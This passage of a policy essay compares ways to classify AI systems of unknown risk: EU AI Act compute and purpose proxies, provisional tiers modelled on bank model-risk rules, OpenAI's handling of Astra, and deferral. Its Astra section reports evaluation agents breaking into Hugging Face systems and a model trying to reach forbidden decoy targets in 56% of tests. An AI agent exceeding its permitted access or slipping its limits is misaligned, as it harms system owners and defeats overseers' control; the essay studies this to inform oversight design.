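Both proxies therefore determine who has to produce the evidence, not how dangerous a model is. A developer whose model is above the compute threshold has to show that it is safe enough for the lighter class, much as under a precautionary default, while the Commission has to show that a model below the threshold belongs in the heavier class.

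Once a model is in the systemic-risk class, its provider can follow the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that it meets the Act's duties. Like the company frameworks, the Code uses tiers. It also accounts for uncertainty about the model itself by requiring a safety margin when a developer decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must allow for weak elicitation in testing, abilities that improve after the assessment, and safeguards that users get around. METR's template therefore varies the margin with the uncertainty of the assessment. The Code gives no figure, so the legal scheme shares the weakness of the company frameworks, which is that nobody knows how large the margin is.

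The Code also lets developers do less testing on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks they have already found acceptable. The developer must have no reason to foresee materially different dangers, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, and there must be no known difference in design or use that would raise the risk. A small model distilled from a larger one could qualify. This rule is reasonable, and it is stricter than relying on a forecast alone because someone has to run the benchmarks. But similarity to an older model is another proxy, and it is only as reliable as the assessment of that model.

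### An office agent under both routes

Suppose a company sells an agent that drafts letters, books meetings, searches files and fills in spreadsheets. Nobody designed it for recruitment, but a manager could give it 200 CVs and ask for the best ten. It runs on the company's own model, which has 100 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so training took about 9 × 10^24 operations.

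If the company advertises the agent "for every task in your office" and says nothing about hiring, paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines makes it high-risk because screening applicants is a listed use, the agent can do it, and managers will try to use it for this. The Article 6(3) exemption would not apply, since ranking candidates involves profiling them.

The company could instead state in its manual, contracts, advertising and terms of service that the agent is not for screening or ranking applicants. The same software would then be minimal-risk for hiring, apart from transparency duties. If its only recruitment feature turned a manager's list of requirements into a job advertisement, the agent might qualify for the exemption, but the company would have to document its reasoning and register the system.

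If a customer ignores the exclusion and uses the agent to rank applicants, Article 25 may treat the customer as the provider of a high-risk system, because it changed the agent's intended purpose. The same article obliges the original provider to help, and under the Omnibus this help includes documentation, known failure modes and technical access. But that duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. The customer might then have none of the evidence it needs to fulfil its duties as a provider.

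On the other route, 9 × 10^24 operations is below the 10^25 threshold, so the company does not have to notify the Commission. But the Act counts all computation used before deployment to improve the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and generating synthetic training data. If the company uses another 1.5 × 10^24 operations to train the model to use office software, the total reaches 1.05 × 10^25 and the presumption applies. Even without this extra training, the Commission could consider designating the model once 10,000 businesses in the EU have signed up, which could happen quickly for an office product.

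Because the company made both the agent and the model, the Commission's AI Office would supervise both under the amended Article 75. If it had built the agent on another company's model, a national authority would normally supervise the agent. The two classes remain independent. A company that treats its agent as high-risk for hiring will examine it for bias and provide for human oversight, but that work would not reveal whether the underlying model can break into computer networks.

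### Dangerous systems below the line

A fixed compute line becomes less accurate as training methods improve, because the same number of operations produces a more capable model. If better techniques brought the same gain as four times the compute, the office agent's model would perform like one trained with 3.6 × 10^25 operations using the older techniques, but the presumption still would not apply. An improvement of that size once triggered a fresh assessment at Anthropic. Letting a model reason for longer when someone uses it can also improve its results without adding to its training compute. The compute rules cover only general-purpose models, so a specialised model, such as one that only designs proteins, may fall outside them. Annex III does not list biological design either.

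The Commission can designate individual models and, under Article 51, change the threshold as technology develops, which gives the Act an advantage over a bare compute rule. But both powers depend on somebody noticing the problem. The scientific panel has little basis for an alert about an untested model below the threshold, and the Commission can't use Article 92 to look for systemic risk in a model it has not yet put in the class. It could designate the model based on user numbers and public benchmarks, which is probably the best option available, although neither measures danger directly.

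The threshold can also cover too many models. The European Commission describes systemic risk in terms of the most advanced models at any given time, or others with equivalent impact, while 10^25 is an absolute number. As the leading models improve, more of the models above the threshold will be far behind them, and their providers will have a better case that these models don't pose systemic risk. For some dangers, accepting that case would be a mistake, because a model that can help a novice make a pathogen can still do so after a stronger one comes out. A weaker model without safeguards adds little danger only if the stronger models on the market also lack them.

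Annex III likewise misses risks from uses that nobody listed. Its defenders would say that most unlisted uses are harmless, and that regulating spam filters to catch a rare exception would waste a lot of effort. That seems right for the average system, but it gives no reason to treat a powerful and unfamiliar one as average.

### Changing the proxy without changing the risk

The office company avoided the high-risk class by editing its documents. Gasiola and colleagues call this sort of behaviour "risk hacking". Providers have an interest in a lower class, so they may adjust whatever features determine the class. Declared purpose is especially easy to adjust because the provider writes it.

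There are some checks on the provider's classification. The draft guidelines require exclusions to be consistent, so a company can't advertise a use and forbid it in the small print. Osborne Clarke adds that customers will not buy a system if they disagree with how the provider has classified it. An employer that could end up with a provider's duties has good reason to examine the classification closely.

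These checks do not cover a provider that describes its product so that it never falls under Annex III. A provider that admits its system falls under Annex III but claims the exemption must document the claim and register the system. A provider that avoids Annex III altogether has neither duty, and Article 80 concerns only systems that a provider has classified as exempt. Authorities still have general powers to investigate, but they have no database entry to start from.

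The Omnibus contains a better model for closing the gap. It bans AI systems intended to produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. It also bans any system that lacks reasonable safeguards and whose capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, so a provider can't escape the ban by declaring a different purpose. The Commission could treat hiring similarly and accept an exclusion only if the agent refuses to rank applicants, or if the provider monitors for such ranking. This would take more work to enforce, because somebody would have to test the refusals, and easy enforcement was one of the main reasons for using a proxy.

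Compute is harder to disguise, because a large training run takes a lot of money, chips and electricity, all of which leave records. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to fine providers of general-purpose models. Splitting a run into stages does not help a company avoid the threshold, because the Act adds up the operations from each stage. But a company might avoid it by training several specialised models, each below the threshold, and selling them as one product that sends each request to the most suitable model. It could also distil a small model from a large one. The preamble counts the operations used to generate the training data, but it does not mention those used to train the larger model. In such cases the Commission would again have to designate the model, which it could do only after finding it.

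### Classes without a method for calculating risk

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. Gasiola and colleagues find that no EU document, from the original impact assessment to the Commission's recent guidelines, contains a specific method for calculating risk. They add that harm to a fundamental right, such as the right to a fair trial, is hard to express as a number.

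Supporters of proxies may reply that a proxy is meant to make the calculation unnecessary, and for most systems it does. A provider of CV-ranking software can learn the software's class without estimating any probability. Even the exemption in Article 6(3) works mainly through its four situations, which describe kinds of task and involve no estimate of harm. The missing method matters more when the Act's proxies have to be corrected. The Commission has to decide whether a new use is as risky as those in Annex III, and two officials could defend opposite answers using the same facts.

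The rebuttal for general-purpose models has a similar problem. A developer above the compute threshold must show that its model poses no systemic risk, but the Act does not specify how much doubt may remain. The phrase "sufficiently substantiated" is as vague as Anthropic's promise to rule out a risk "to our satisfaction". The important difference is that the Commission, which has no product to sell, decides whether the evidence is good enough. Gasiola and colleagues warn that leaving the method to providers could lead them to put their systems in too low a class. By that reasoning, the exemption for listed uses is weaker than the rebuttal, because the provider applies the test to its own system and the result takes effect unless an authority objects.

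## The view that systems should get a provisional tier with limits

A precautionary default gives an untested system a strict class, and a proxy gives it a class that is easy to check, but neither sets a deadline for measuring the risk. A provisional tier sets one and allows limited use of the system in the meantime. Banks have used financial models in roughly this way for years, and OpenAI treated Astra similarly in August 2026.

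### What limited use can reveal

Some evidence about a system exists only after people have used it. A bank can't learn how often a new kind of borrower defaults until it has lent to some and waited. Under the joint 2011 guidance from the Federal Reserve and the OCC, one of the main checks on a model was to compare its forecasts with what later happened, over a period its developers had not used to build it. A bank that has never lent to these borrowers can't run this check before it starts lending to them.

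Supporters of a provisional tier argue that a bank with an unvalidated lending model should use it to lend a little. If the bank waits for validation, it may never get the evidence that validation requires, and if it uses the model for all its lending, an error could be very expensive. A limit caps the loss even when nobody can estimate how likely it is. A bank that lends at most $10 million through a new model can lose at most $10 million in principal, however bad the model is.

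A provisional tier works well for harms that grow with use and show up quickly, but much less well for rare disasters. To rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, a company needs about 30,000 uses without a failure, so a trial with 500 customers would reveal almost nothing. Limiting use may not limit the damage either, because if a model can help someone make a pathogen, one malicious user could be enough. For dangers like these, use has to be limited to testing in a secure environment, which makes the provisional tier close to a precautionary default with a deadline.

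### The parts of a provisional tier

A sound provisional tier has six parts:

- The trigger is the fact that puts a system in the tier, such as a new use or a test result that leaves its class open.
- The limits on use restrict who may use the system, for what, how often, or with how much at stake.
- The evidence owed is a list of results that would settle the class. Somebody writes it before use begins and names the people who must deliver it.
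- The expiry is the date or event that ends the tier.
- The fallback class is where the system goes if the evidence has not arrived by then.
- The re-rating authority is the person or body that may move the system up or down, or extend the tier.

The fallback class is the easiest part to forget. Without one, the system stays in the temporary class after the expiry date until somebody decides to move it. The list of required evidence matters almost as much. A temporary class that sets limits but requires no evidence amounts to a medium rating, which is a poor answer to unknown risk.

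The trigger for the provisional tier should be a gap in the evidence that using the system can fill. If the owner's wish to start early is enough, every system will qualify.

### How banks use models they have not validated

Four supervisory documents contain most of these parts. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, replaced the 2011 American guidance, SR 11-7. *Guideline E-23*, from Canada's federal financial supervisor, OSFI, takes effect in May 2027 for the banks and insurers OSFI oversees. The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), or SS1/23, has applied since May 2024 to banks that use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold.

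| Document | How a model gets provisional status | Limits in the meantime | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 11-7 (US, until April 2026) | The bank has too little data to validate it, or control staff grant a temporary exception | Compensating controls and limits on use | A timeline for completing validation, in the case of exceptions |
| SR 26-2 (US, since April 2026) | Circumstances such as an urgent business need | Limits on use or closer monitoring, as the bank sees fit | No timeline |
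| E-23 (Canada, from May 2027) | Every new model gets a provisional rating | Limits that depend on the rating and the review | Confirmation of the rating at review or approval |
| SS1/23 (UK, since May 2024) | Any use of an unvalidated model counts as an exception | Adjusted outputs and other controls | The exception must be temporary, with no maximum length |

In 2026, the American guidance changed its grounds for using a model before validation. Both versions, SR 11-7 and SR 26-2, expect banks to validate most models before first use. In SR 11-7, the main reason for an exception was a lack of data, which using the model could supply. The example in SR 26-2 is an urgent business need. Urgency explains why a bank wants to start sooner, but the bank might have been able to collect the evidence first. SR 26-2 also leaves out the timeline, although a bank can still set one.

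Canada's provisional rating determines how much scrutiny a new model gets before approval, but does not give permission to use the model. OSFI allows institutions to confirm the temporary rating when they review or approve the model, and expects them to revisit it after a trigger event, such as a drop in performance or a material change in use. If a bank initially rates a model too low, the review will be lighter and may confirm the low rating. E-23 does not set a starting rating for new models, so a cautious bank would start them high.

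The Prudential Regulation Authority does more to stop banks from treating unknown risk as low risk. It expects them to rate each model's materiality and complexity, and to account for uncertainty when they assign the tier. For example, the tier should reflect the extra uncertainty if the data used to build a model do not represent the bank's actual customers. SS1/23 also comes closest to attaching consequences to delay. Banks must apply "post-model adjustments" to correct the outputs of unvalidated models for risks the models miss. They must also set triggers that require them to validate and repair a model if they rely on an adjustment for too long.

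Who decides whether a model stays provisional matters as much as when they decide. Under SR 11-7, validators were generally supposed to have no stake in whether a model passed, and control staff could restrict its use. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm comparison, notes that SR 26-2 puts less emphasis on this independence. Banks are still expected to challenge models objectively, but the new guidance ties the quality of validation to the rigour of the review rather than to the bank's organisational structure. This flexibility is useful for small teams but riskier for a provisional model, because the people who want to keep using it may be the ones judging the evidence.

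None of the four documents specifies a fallback class. Under SR 11-7, banks were supposed to reject a model if validation found faults too severe to fix, but that rule didn't cover models nobody had validated.

### An unvalidated credit model for small loans

Suppose a bank builds a model that predicts whether self-employed applicants will default within a year. When its validators find that they can't test the forecasts because the bank has made very few loans of this kind, the model goes into the provisional tier. The bank then uses it only for loans of up to $2,000, and for no more than 5,000 of them, so it lends at most $10 million through the model. To be conservative, the bank also multiplies every predicted probability of default by 1.5, so a forecast of 4% becomes 6%, and it lends to nobody whose adjusted probability is above 6%.

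The bank makes all the loans within six months and sets the review for month 18, when every loan will have a full year's record. The lending team must give the validators the default figures and an early count of missed payments. The head of validation, who does not report to the lending team, decides the model's class. If the validators do not have the figures by the review date, the model moves to the high-risk class and the bank stops using it to make loans until a full validation is complete.

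Suppose the model's average forecast for the 5,000 borrowers is 3%, or 150 defaults. If borrowers default independently, chance alone would put the number between about 126 and 174 in 95% of cases. The adjusted forecast is 225.

- With 155 defaults, the result fits the original forecast. The head of validation can consider dropping the adjustment and giving the model an ordinary rating.
- With 200, the model understates the risk, but the adjustment has covered the error. The bank should keep the adjustment while it repairs the model.
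- With 300, even the adjusted forecast was much too low, and the bank should stop using the model.

The adjustment protects the bank against only some errors. SR 11-7 warned that a correction that looks conservative may not be if the model itself is wrong. If the model gives its riskiest borrowers a forecast of 1%, for instance, multiplying by 1.5 raises it only to 1.5%, and they still get their loans. The Federal Reserve also cautioned that conservatism can become an excuse for not improving a model.

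The results would cover only small loans, made to people the model approved, in the economic conditions of those 18 months. If the economy was calm, the results would be weak evidence of how the model would perform in a recession, when many borrowers default together. If the bank wants to use the model for $50,000 loans, it should start a new provisional period, because it has not tested the model on loans that large.

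The small size of the trial creates another problem under SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve advises banks to judge a model's inherent risk, including its complexity and the quality of its data, in the context of its materiality. Materiality depends partly on exposure, which is usually smaller for a smaller portfolio. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and $10 million is about 0.03% of that. A bank could reasonably call the model immaterial and do little more than monitor it. Because of the cap that makes the trial safe, the bank would then skip the validation the trial was meant to allow. To avoid this, the bank should plan the validation around the lending it eventually hopes to do with the model.

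The $10 million cap also limits only the bank's losses. The model could wrongly turn down 50,000 applicants without the bank losing any principal. A regulator that classes credit scoring as high-risk because of harm to applicants would need a different limit, such as a cap on the number of applications or human review of every refusal.

### How OpenAI handled Astra in August 2026

Company frameworks have no formal provisional tier, but Astra's treatment had several of its parts.

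- **6 August.** After several days of internal evaluations, and with experts' assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability.
- **7 August.** OpenAI announced the conclusion and paused internal work that did not yet meet its new security requirements, which included isolated test environments, tighter limits on network and tool access, and stronger protection for the model's weights. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that the company had voluntarily told the White House it would delay the release.
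- **The following weeks.** OpenAI gathered more evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of attack skills, but the company worried about contamination, meaning that the model might have met the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, and Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Experts also had the model look for unknown flaws in well-protected software, and it found some and turned them into working attacks.
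- **1 September.** In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company designated Astra as Critical, the first model it had placed at that level. The safety overview for the released model followed two days later.

The trigger and the limits were clear, and testing continued under stricter controls until it produced an answer. The contamination problem also shows why gathering the evidence took more than a few days. OpenAI needed a fresh test before it could trust a perfect score that looked decisive, and it could not have run that test without some continued use of the model.

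Other parts of a provisional tier were missing, at least in public. OpenAI announced no expiry date and did not say what would happen if the evidence stayed inconclusive. It planned to involve government agencies and outside safety organisations in testing, but made the final decision itself. It settled the question quickly, 25 days after the announcement, but it had a reason to hurry because it wanted to release the model and needed to settle the safeguards first. A company that could already sell a provisional product might have been slower.

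OpenAI kept some limits in place when it decided Astra's risk class. It planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers, then to more people doing defensive work. It also expected that the safeguards would interrupt some legitimate work at first and that it would adjust them later.

OpenAI also halted some frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after agents running a cyber evaluation broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. OpenAI used the pause to make its training infrastructure more secure, for example through better isolation and monitoring. It then resumed smaller-scale work but held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra, one of which it restarted on 28 August. The pause and restarts were separate from Astra's classification, though they are easy to confuse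 with it.

The incident does bear on provisional tiers in another way, because the agents caused it during a test. A cap on small loans holds as long as the bank's software counts correctly, but a limit on an AI agent can fail if the agent finds a way around it. OpenAI therefore placed decoy targets around the hardest tasks from the evaluation involved in the incident, to see how its models behave when a forbidden shortcut is available. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but the network was simulated, and OpenAI still added monitors that can stop the model. Anyone who puts a capable agent in a provisional tier should test the limits before relying on them.

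### Whether provisional status becomes permanent

Once a model is in daily use without obvious problems, nobody hurries to finish checking it, because its owner has other work and the validators have newer models to check. SR 11-7 warned that users may wrongly believe a model's risk is low because its decisions have turned out well for the bank.

Some of the best evidence comes from the Federal Reserve itself, whose supervisors use statistical models to spot banks in trouble and decide which parts of a bank to examine most closely. Its inspector general, an internal watchdog, examined how it had overseen two groups of these models in 2020 and 2021. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Enhance the Effectiveness of Certain Aspects of Its Model* (2022) found that most of the models in use had not gone through either the required internal review or independent validation. The review committee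 was short of staff and had to examine new models as well as a backlog of models already in use when it was formed in 2019.

The Federal Reserve had told banks since 2011 to validate their models, so the delay was not due to ignorance of the principle. The watchdog recommended a plan with expected completion dates and a procedure for telling users that a model had not yet been validated. The Federal Reserve agreed to both. These models had no formal provisional tier, so the case shows what can happen when models are used before validation and there is no deadline for validating them. Banks seem to have similar staffing problems. A survey by RMA, an association for risk managers, found that cost was the main barrier to fully staffing their model risk teams.

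Defenders of provisional tiers reply that escalation should be automatic. When the tier expires, the system moves to the high-risk class unless the re-rating authority has received the evidence and decided otherwise. The owner then has to produce evidence to keep a popular and perhaps profitable system in use, rather than somebody having to withdraw it. I expect this would help a great deal, but the bank documents can't be used to test it because none of them makes escalation automatic.

 

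Extensions are a weak point of a provisional tier. By the time the tier expires, thousands of customers may depend on the system, and its owner will ask for more time, sometimes with good reason. When supervisors at the Federal Reserve find a problem at a large bank, the bank can ask for a later deadline if it gives reasons, a new completion date and interim milestones. A provisional tier could require the same and also tighten the system's limits. For example, if the credit model's owner misses the review date, an extension might lower the cap from $10 million to $5 million. Someone outside the lending team should decide whether to grant the extension.

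The reviewer can also cause the delay. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board’s and Reserve Banks’ Practices for Following Up on Safety and* (2026) looked at 15 hand-picked supervisory findings, six of them from reviews that compared several banks. Supervisors took several months to close five of those six after the banks had submitted evidence of their repairs, mostly because they waited for the next annual review. The sample is small and the findings were not specifically about model validation, but the same thing could happen under a provisional tier. An owner that delivered everything on time would then see its system escalated because nobody had read the evidence. It would be fairer to pause the owner's deadline once it submits complete evidence, keep the limits in place, and give the reviewer a deadline too. The reviewer would need to be able to reject thin submissions quickly, or owners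 would send them in just to pause the deadline.

Automatic rules also depend on accurate records. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025), a set of slides for a meeting with banks, described cases in which a bank's policy and its model inventory disagreed. For example, a policy might set medium as the minimum complexity rating for AI models while the inventory listed them as low. A bank that misapplies a simple minimum could also miss an expiry date, so someone independent of the model's owner needs to check the inventory and have the authority to switch the model off.

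## The view that classification should wait

Supporters of deferral would not yet put an unassessed system in any class, even a provisional one. American bank regulators took this approach to generative AI in April 2026, and the European Union postponed its high-risk rules three months later, for different reasons.

### The case for waiting

Anyone who writes a category early has to guess which features of a technology will matter, and a bad guess can last a long time. American banks worked under the 2011 model risk guidance for 15 years. Regulators wrote it with models that produce numbers in mind, such as a borrower's probability of default. Even in the 2026 text, the Federal Reserve and other agencies define a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates". A chatbot that answers customers' letters makes no forecast that validators could compare with later events,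 so a bank that put it in this category would spend money on checks that reveal little.

American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion piece critical of the agencies, concedes that applying the old guidance rigidly to large language models left banks unsure how to comply and slowed careful deployment. Another American Banker opinion piece, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, argues that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. It interprets the 2011 guidance as a defence against bad models, and the new guidance as recognising that a bank also takes a risk by not using models. The American Bankers Association, which represents the industry, welcomed the change as making room for responsible innovation.

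Waiting also keeps options open, which can save money. Suppose a regulator has to choose between two sets of controls, each of which would cost banks $100 million to build, and only one of which works. If the regulator chooses now, there is a 50% chance that the banks will have to build the second set too, so the expected cost is $150 million. If a year's wait is certain to reveal the right set, the cost falls to $100 million. Waiting therefore saves $50 million on average, but leaves the banks without controls for a year. If the right set would prevent harm worth h dollars a year, choosing now would prevent h/2 on average during that year, so waiting is better only if h is below $100 million.

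Whether waiting is worthwhile depends heavily on how much people learn during the year. If there is only a 20% chance that the year settles the question, the expected saving drops to $10 million, and waiting is worthwhile only if h is below $20 million. Fast technical progress may slow learning about risk, because each new version of a system makes the evidence about the last one less useful. Supporters of deferral tend to assume that fast progress speeds this learning up.

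### Generative AI in American banks

The footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the April guidance but keeps other kinds of AI in scope, such as an ordinary neural network that scores borrowers. Banks choose their own controls for the excluded systems, but the agencies warn in another footnote that supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on "unsafe or unsound practices" that stem from poor management of model risk. Laws on how a bank uses an AI system's output, such as fair lending laws, did not change.

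Supervisors may now find the general duty to operate soundly harder to enforce. On 27 August, the OCC (2026) announced a final rule, issued jointly with the deposit insurer FDIC, on unsafe or unsound practices and on the formal notices requiring banks to fix problems. The OCC wants supervisors to concentrate on the most significant risks. In October, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the Senate Banking Committee's top Democrat urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, arguing that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-enabled risks. The concern seems reasonable, especially for unassessed systems, since an examiner may struggle to show that a risk is significant when nobody has measured it.

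In April the OCC expected the agencies to issue a request for information, a formal call for public input, "in the near future". Nearly three months later, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy CRA, still described the request as planned. It is unclear whether the agencies have issued it since.

Bank examiners had nonetheless begun to raise AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited Reuters. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reported that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (Harker, 2026) argued the same month that examiners already had tools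 for checking that AI systems operate safely. By October, six people had told Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), for *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, that regulators were stepping up efforts to contain AI risks.

On 4 November the OCC issued *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its own examiners. The title is a recent executive order's term for AI in general. The framework is mainly for the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out. It suggests that a bank could classify each use by the consequences of failure, how far the system acts on its own and how closely people oversee it, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. The OCC (2026) explains that a simple rules-based agent that can start payments could therefore be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write drafts. A summary by the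 law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), adds other possible factors, including whether the bank can reverse a decision and what the system has permission to do.

The November factors are probably the best evidence that waiting helped. They suit agents much better than the April guidance, whose materiality rating reveals little about what an agent can do without asking anyone. But people already knew in April that an agent with access to payments is riskier than one without, so the agencies could perhaps have written much the same list then.

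The wait is also not really over, because the framework creates no supervisory expectations or enforceable standards for banks, as Morrison Foerster points out. The OCC calls it a living document and labels its risk tiers "illustrative". A bank's lawyers will still read it closely to learn what an examiner might ask.

The critic in American Banker agrees with the agencies' decision to remove a framework that did not fit, but thinks they should have replaced it. Under the 2011 guidance, each model had a named owner and an independent validator. Agents often work in chains, each using the previous one's output, so an error can spread through a whole process without any single owner noticing. The piece cites a Deloitte report in which nearly three-quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature way of governing them. These figures are for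 companies in general, and banks may well do better, but if they resemble other companies, many lack the governance that the April footnote relies on.

Insurance may not fill the gap either. Since January 2026, standard policy wording has let American insurers exclude generative AI from general liability cover. In September, Pape (2026) reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that some state attorneys general wanted Congress to intervene, the opposite approach to that of the agencies that had excluded agentic AI from their guidance.

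### The postponed rules in the EU

The official reasons for postponing the high-risk rules, given in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), are mostly about preparation. The technical standards that would show companies how to comply were late, and so were the guidance and the national authorities. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date of 2 August 2026 would raise costs too much. They did not postpone the rules on the grounds that hiring software or credit scoring was too poorly understood to classify.

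EU lawmakers delayed the AI Act's rules for listed uses, such as hiring, by 16 months to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products by a year to 2 August 2028. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), the amendment appeared on 24 July and was to take effect three days later. That was six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied.

These reasons support the argument about wasted compliance money, since a company that builds its controls before the standard exists may have to rebuild them, but not the argument that early categories become hard to change. The amendment leaves the eight areas of Annex III unchanged, so the delay does not by itself correct any categories that are wrong.

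Opponents can answer that late standards make the duties harder to meet but don't reduce the harm to a wrongly rejected job applicant. Some duties also depend less on technical standards than others. A provider can keep records and design its system so that a person can overrule it before a standards body has settled the details. Legislators could have started with those duties and postponed the rest. I find this the more convincing position for listed uses, where the harm is familiar and people are already using the systems.

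The delay also rewards companies that were slow to prepare, since they could keep for another 16 months the money that competitors had already spent preparing for August 2026. Everyone now has some reason to expect another extension. The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply even if the standards are late again, unless legislators pass another amendment. Some of the help will arrive late in any case, because the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for monitoring systems after sale, only three months before providers of listed systems have to comply.

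### Systems already on the market

For some systems, the postponement could become permanent. Article 111(2) of the AI Act exempts systems placed on the market before a cut-off date from the high-risk rules, unless their design later changes significantly. The cut-off was originally 2 August 2026 for all such systems. The Omnibus replaced it with the date on which the high-risk rules apply. On the natural reading, the cut-off is now 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers of AI in regulated products thus gained two extra years to qualify for the exemption, although their duties start only one year later than planned.

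The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's preamble that a provider qualifies for the exemption if it lawfully put at least one unit on the market or into service before the cut-off. Later units of the same type and model are then exempt too, without further certification, as long as the design stays the same.

Suppose two companies make equally good CV-ranking systems for private employers, and neither has tested its system for bias. The first company sells one licence on 1 December 2027 and 10,000 more over the next five years. The second sells its first licence on 3 December. Only the second has to set up a risk management system, write the technical documentation and have the product's conformity assessed, because it made its first sale two days later.

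The company that made the early sale had a reason to launch before it finished testing, and it now also has a reason not to change the design. If it discovers that the system ranks older applicants too low, a thorough repair might count as a significant change and subject the company to every duty it had avoided. It is also unclear which changes are significant. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", which the Act defines partly by what the provider planned for in its first conformity assessment, but an exempt system may never have had that assessment.

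There are decent reasons for some exemption. Manufacturers can't easily redesign products that customers have already installed, and buyers want to know that a lawful purchase will remain lawful. A provider that replaces its underlying language model every few months could soon lose the exemption by making a significant change, but a fixed scoring formula might stay exempt for decades.

But legislators could have given the exemption an end date, as they did elsewhere in the same article. High-risk systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody changes them. Providers whose generative AI was on the market before August 2026 got four extra months, until 2 December, to start marking its output as artificial. A similar deadline for high-risk systems sold to private customers would give existing products time to adapt and remove most of the reward for rushing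 them to market.

### Asking an authority to decide

A developer that can't tell which class its system belongs in could also ask an authority. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies to review in advance whether their AI is "high-impact", roughly its term for high-risk. Under Article 33, they may ask the science ministry to confirm the answer. Vietnam's AI law, in force since March 2026, also requires providers to classify their own systems, but lets them ask the science ministry for guidance if they can't determine the risk level.

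Referral works well when the doubt is about what the law means. If a company doesn't know whether software that schedules interviews counts as hiring software, an official can decide from a description of the product, and the ministry can publish the answer for everyone else. Referral works much less well when nobody has tested the system, because the official knows even less about it than the developer does. Without the power to demand tests, the ministry would have to guess how to classify the system.

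Developers also choose whether to ask for a ruling. A developer that expects an unwelcome answer may instead classify its own system as low-risk and hope that nobody checks. It has more reason to ask if a ruling protects it from later penalties, or if the penalty for a wrong guess is high.

Referral still doesn't settle how to treat a system before the answer arrives, and authorities can be slow. Under the Omnibus, when national authorities ask the EU's AI Office to act on a system it supervises, the office has up to four months just to tell them whether it will. Letting a developer sell its system during such a wait in effect puts the system in the lightest class, while barring the sale applies a precautionary default.

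### Duties during the wait

Deferral can come with interim duties, which require somebody to limit the harm or gather evidence while a system's class is undecided. Without those duties, an unassessed system is in much the same position as one in the residual class.

| Case | What is on hold | Duties in the meantime | Type of deferral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative and agentic AI in American banks | Shared federal guidance on rating and validation | The bank's own controls, and the general duty to operate soundly | With interim duties, though vague ones |
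| AI in EU-regulated products, such as medical devices | The AI Act's high-risk rules, until August 2028 | Existing product safety law | With interim duties |
| Listed uses in the EU, such as hiring | The AI Act's high-risk rules, until December 2027 | Only general law, such as data protection, and the Act's bans and transparency rules | Without interim duties for the high-risk class |
| Exempt systems sold to private customers in the EU | The AI Act's high-risk rules, until the design changes significantly | The same law as before the rules applied | Without interim duties for the high-risk class |
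| Referral to a ministry | The system's class, until the ministry answers | Whatever the national law requires before an answer | Either |

Even the duties in the table may not cover risks specific to AI. A medical device still has to pass its ordinary safety assessment, but European legislators added the AI Act's requirements to deal with problems such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. The American duty is broader, but a bank can't easily tell from it how much testing is enough.

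None of these arrangements does much to ensure that regulators learn more during the wait. In the earlier calculation, a lower chance of learning the answer sharply reduced the amount of harm at which waiting was still justified. Legislators could raise that chance by requiring every company that uses a deferred system to log the system's failures and report the serious ones. This duty would not depend on a risk class, so it could start at once. The American agencies' request for information could also help, but banks with the most worrying results would be free not to reply.

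## Which mistake costs more

A scheme can misclassify an unassessed system in two ways. It can put a harmless system in the high-risk class, so that somebody pays for unnecessary safeguards, or it can leave a dangerous system in a low class, so that other people are harmed. Supporters of a precautionary default mostly fear leaving a dangerous system unguarded, while supporters of deferral worry more about wasted safeguards. Much of their disagreement is about how serious each mistake is.

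### The break-even probability

Let C be the cost of the safeguards, including engineering, computing power, delay and lost sales. Let p be the probability that the system is dangerous, L the harm a dangerous system would do without the safeguards, and r the share of that harm the safeguards would prevent.

The safeguards cost C whether or not the system is dangerous. They save r × L if it is dangerous and nothing if it is harmless, so on average they save p × r × L. They are worth their cost if p × r × L is greater than C. Dividing both sides by r × L gives the break-even probability:

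**p\* = C / (r × L)**

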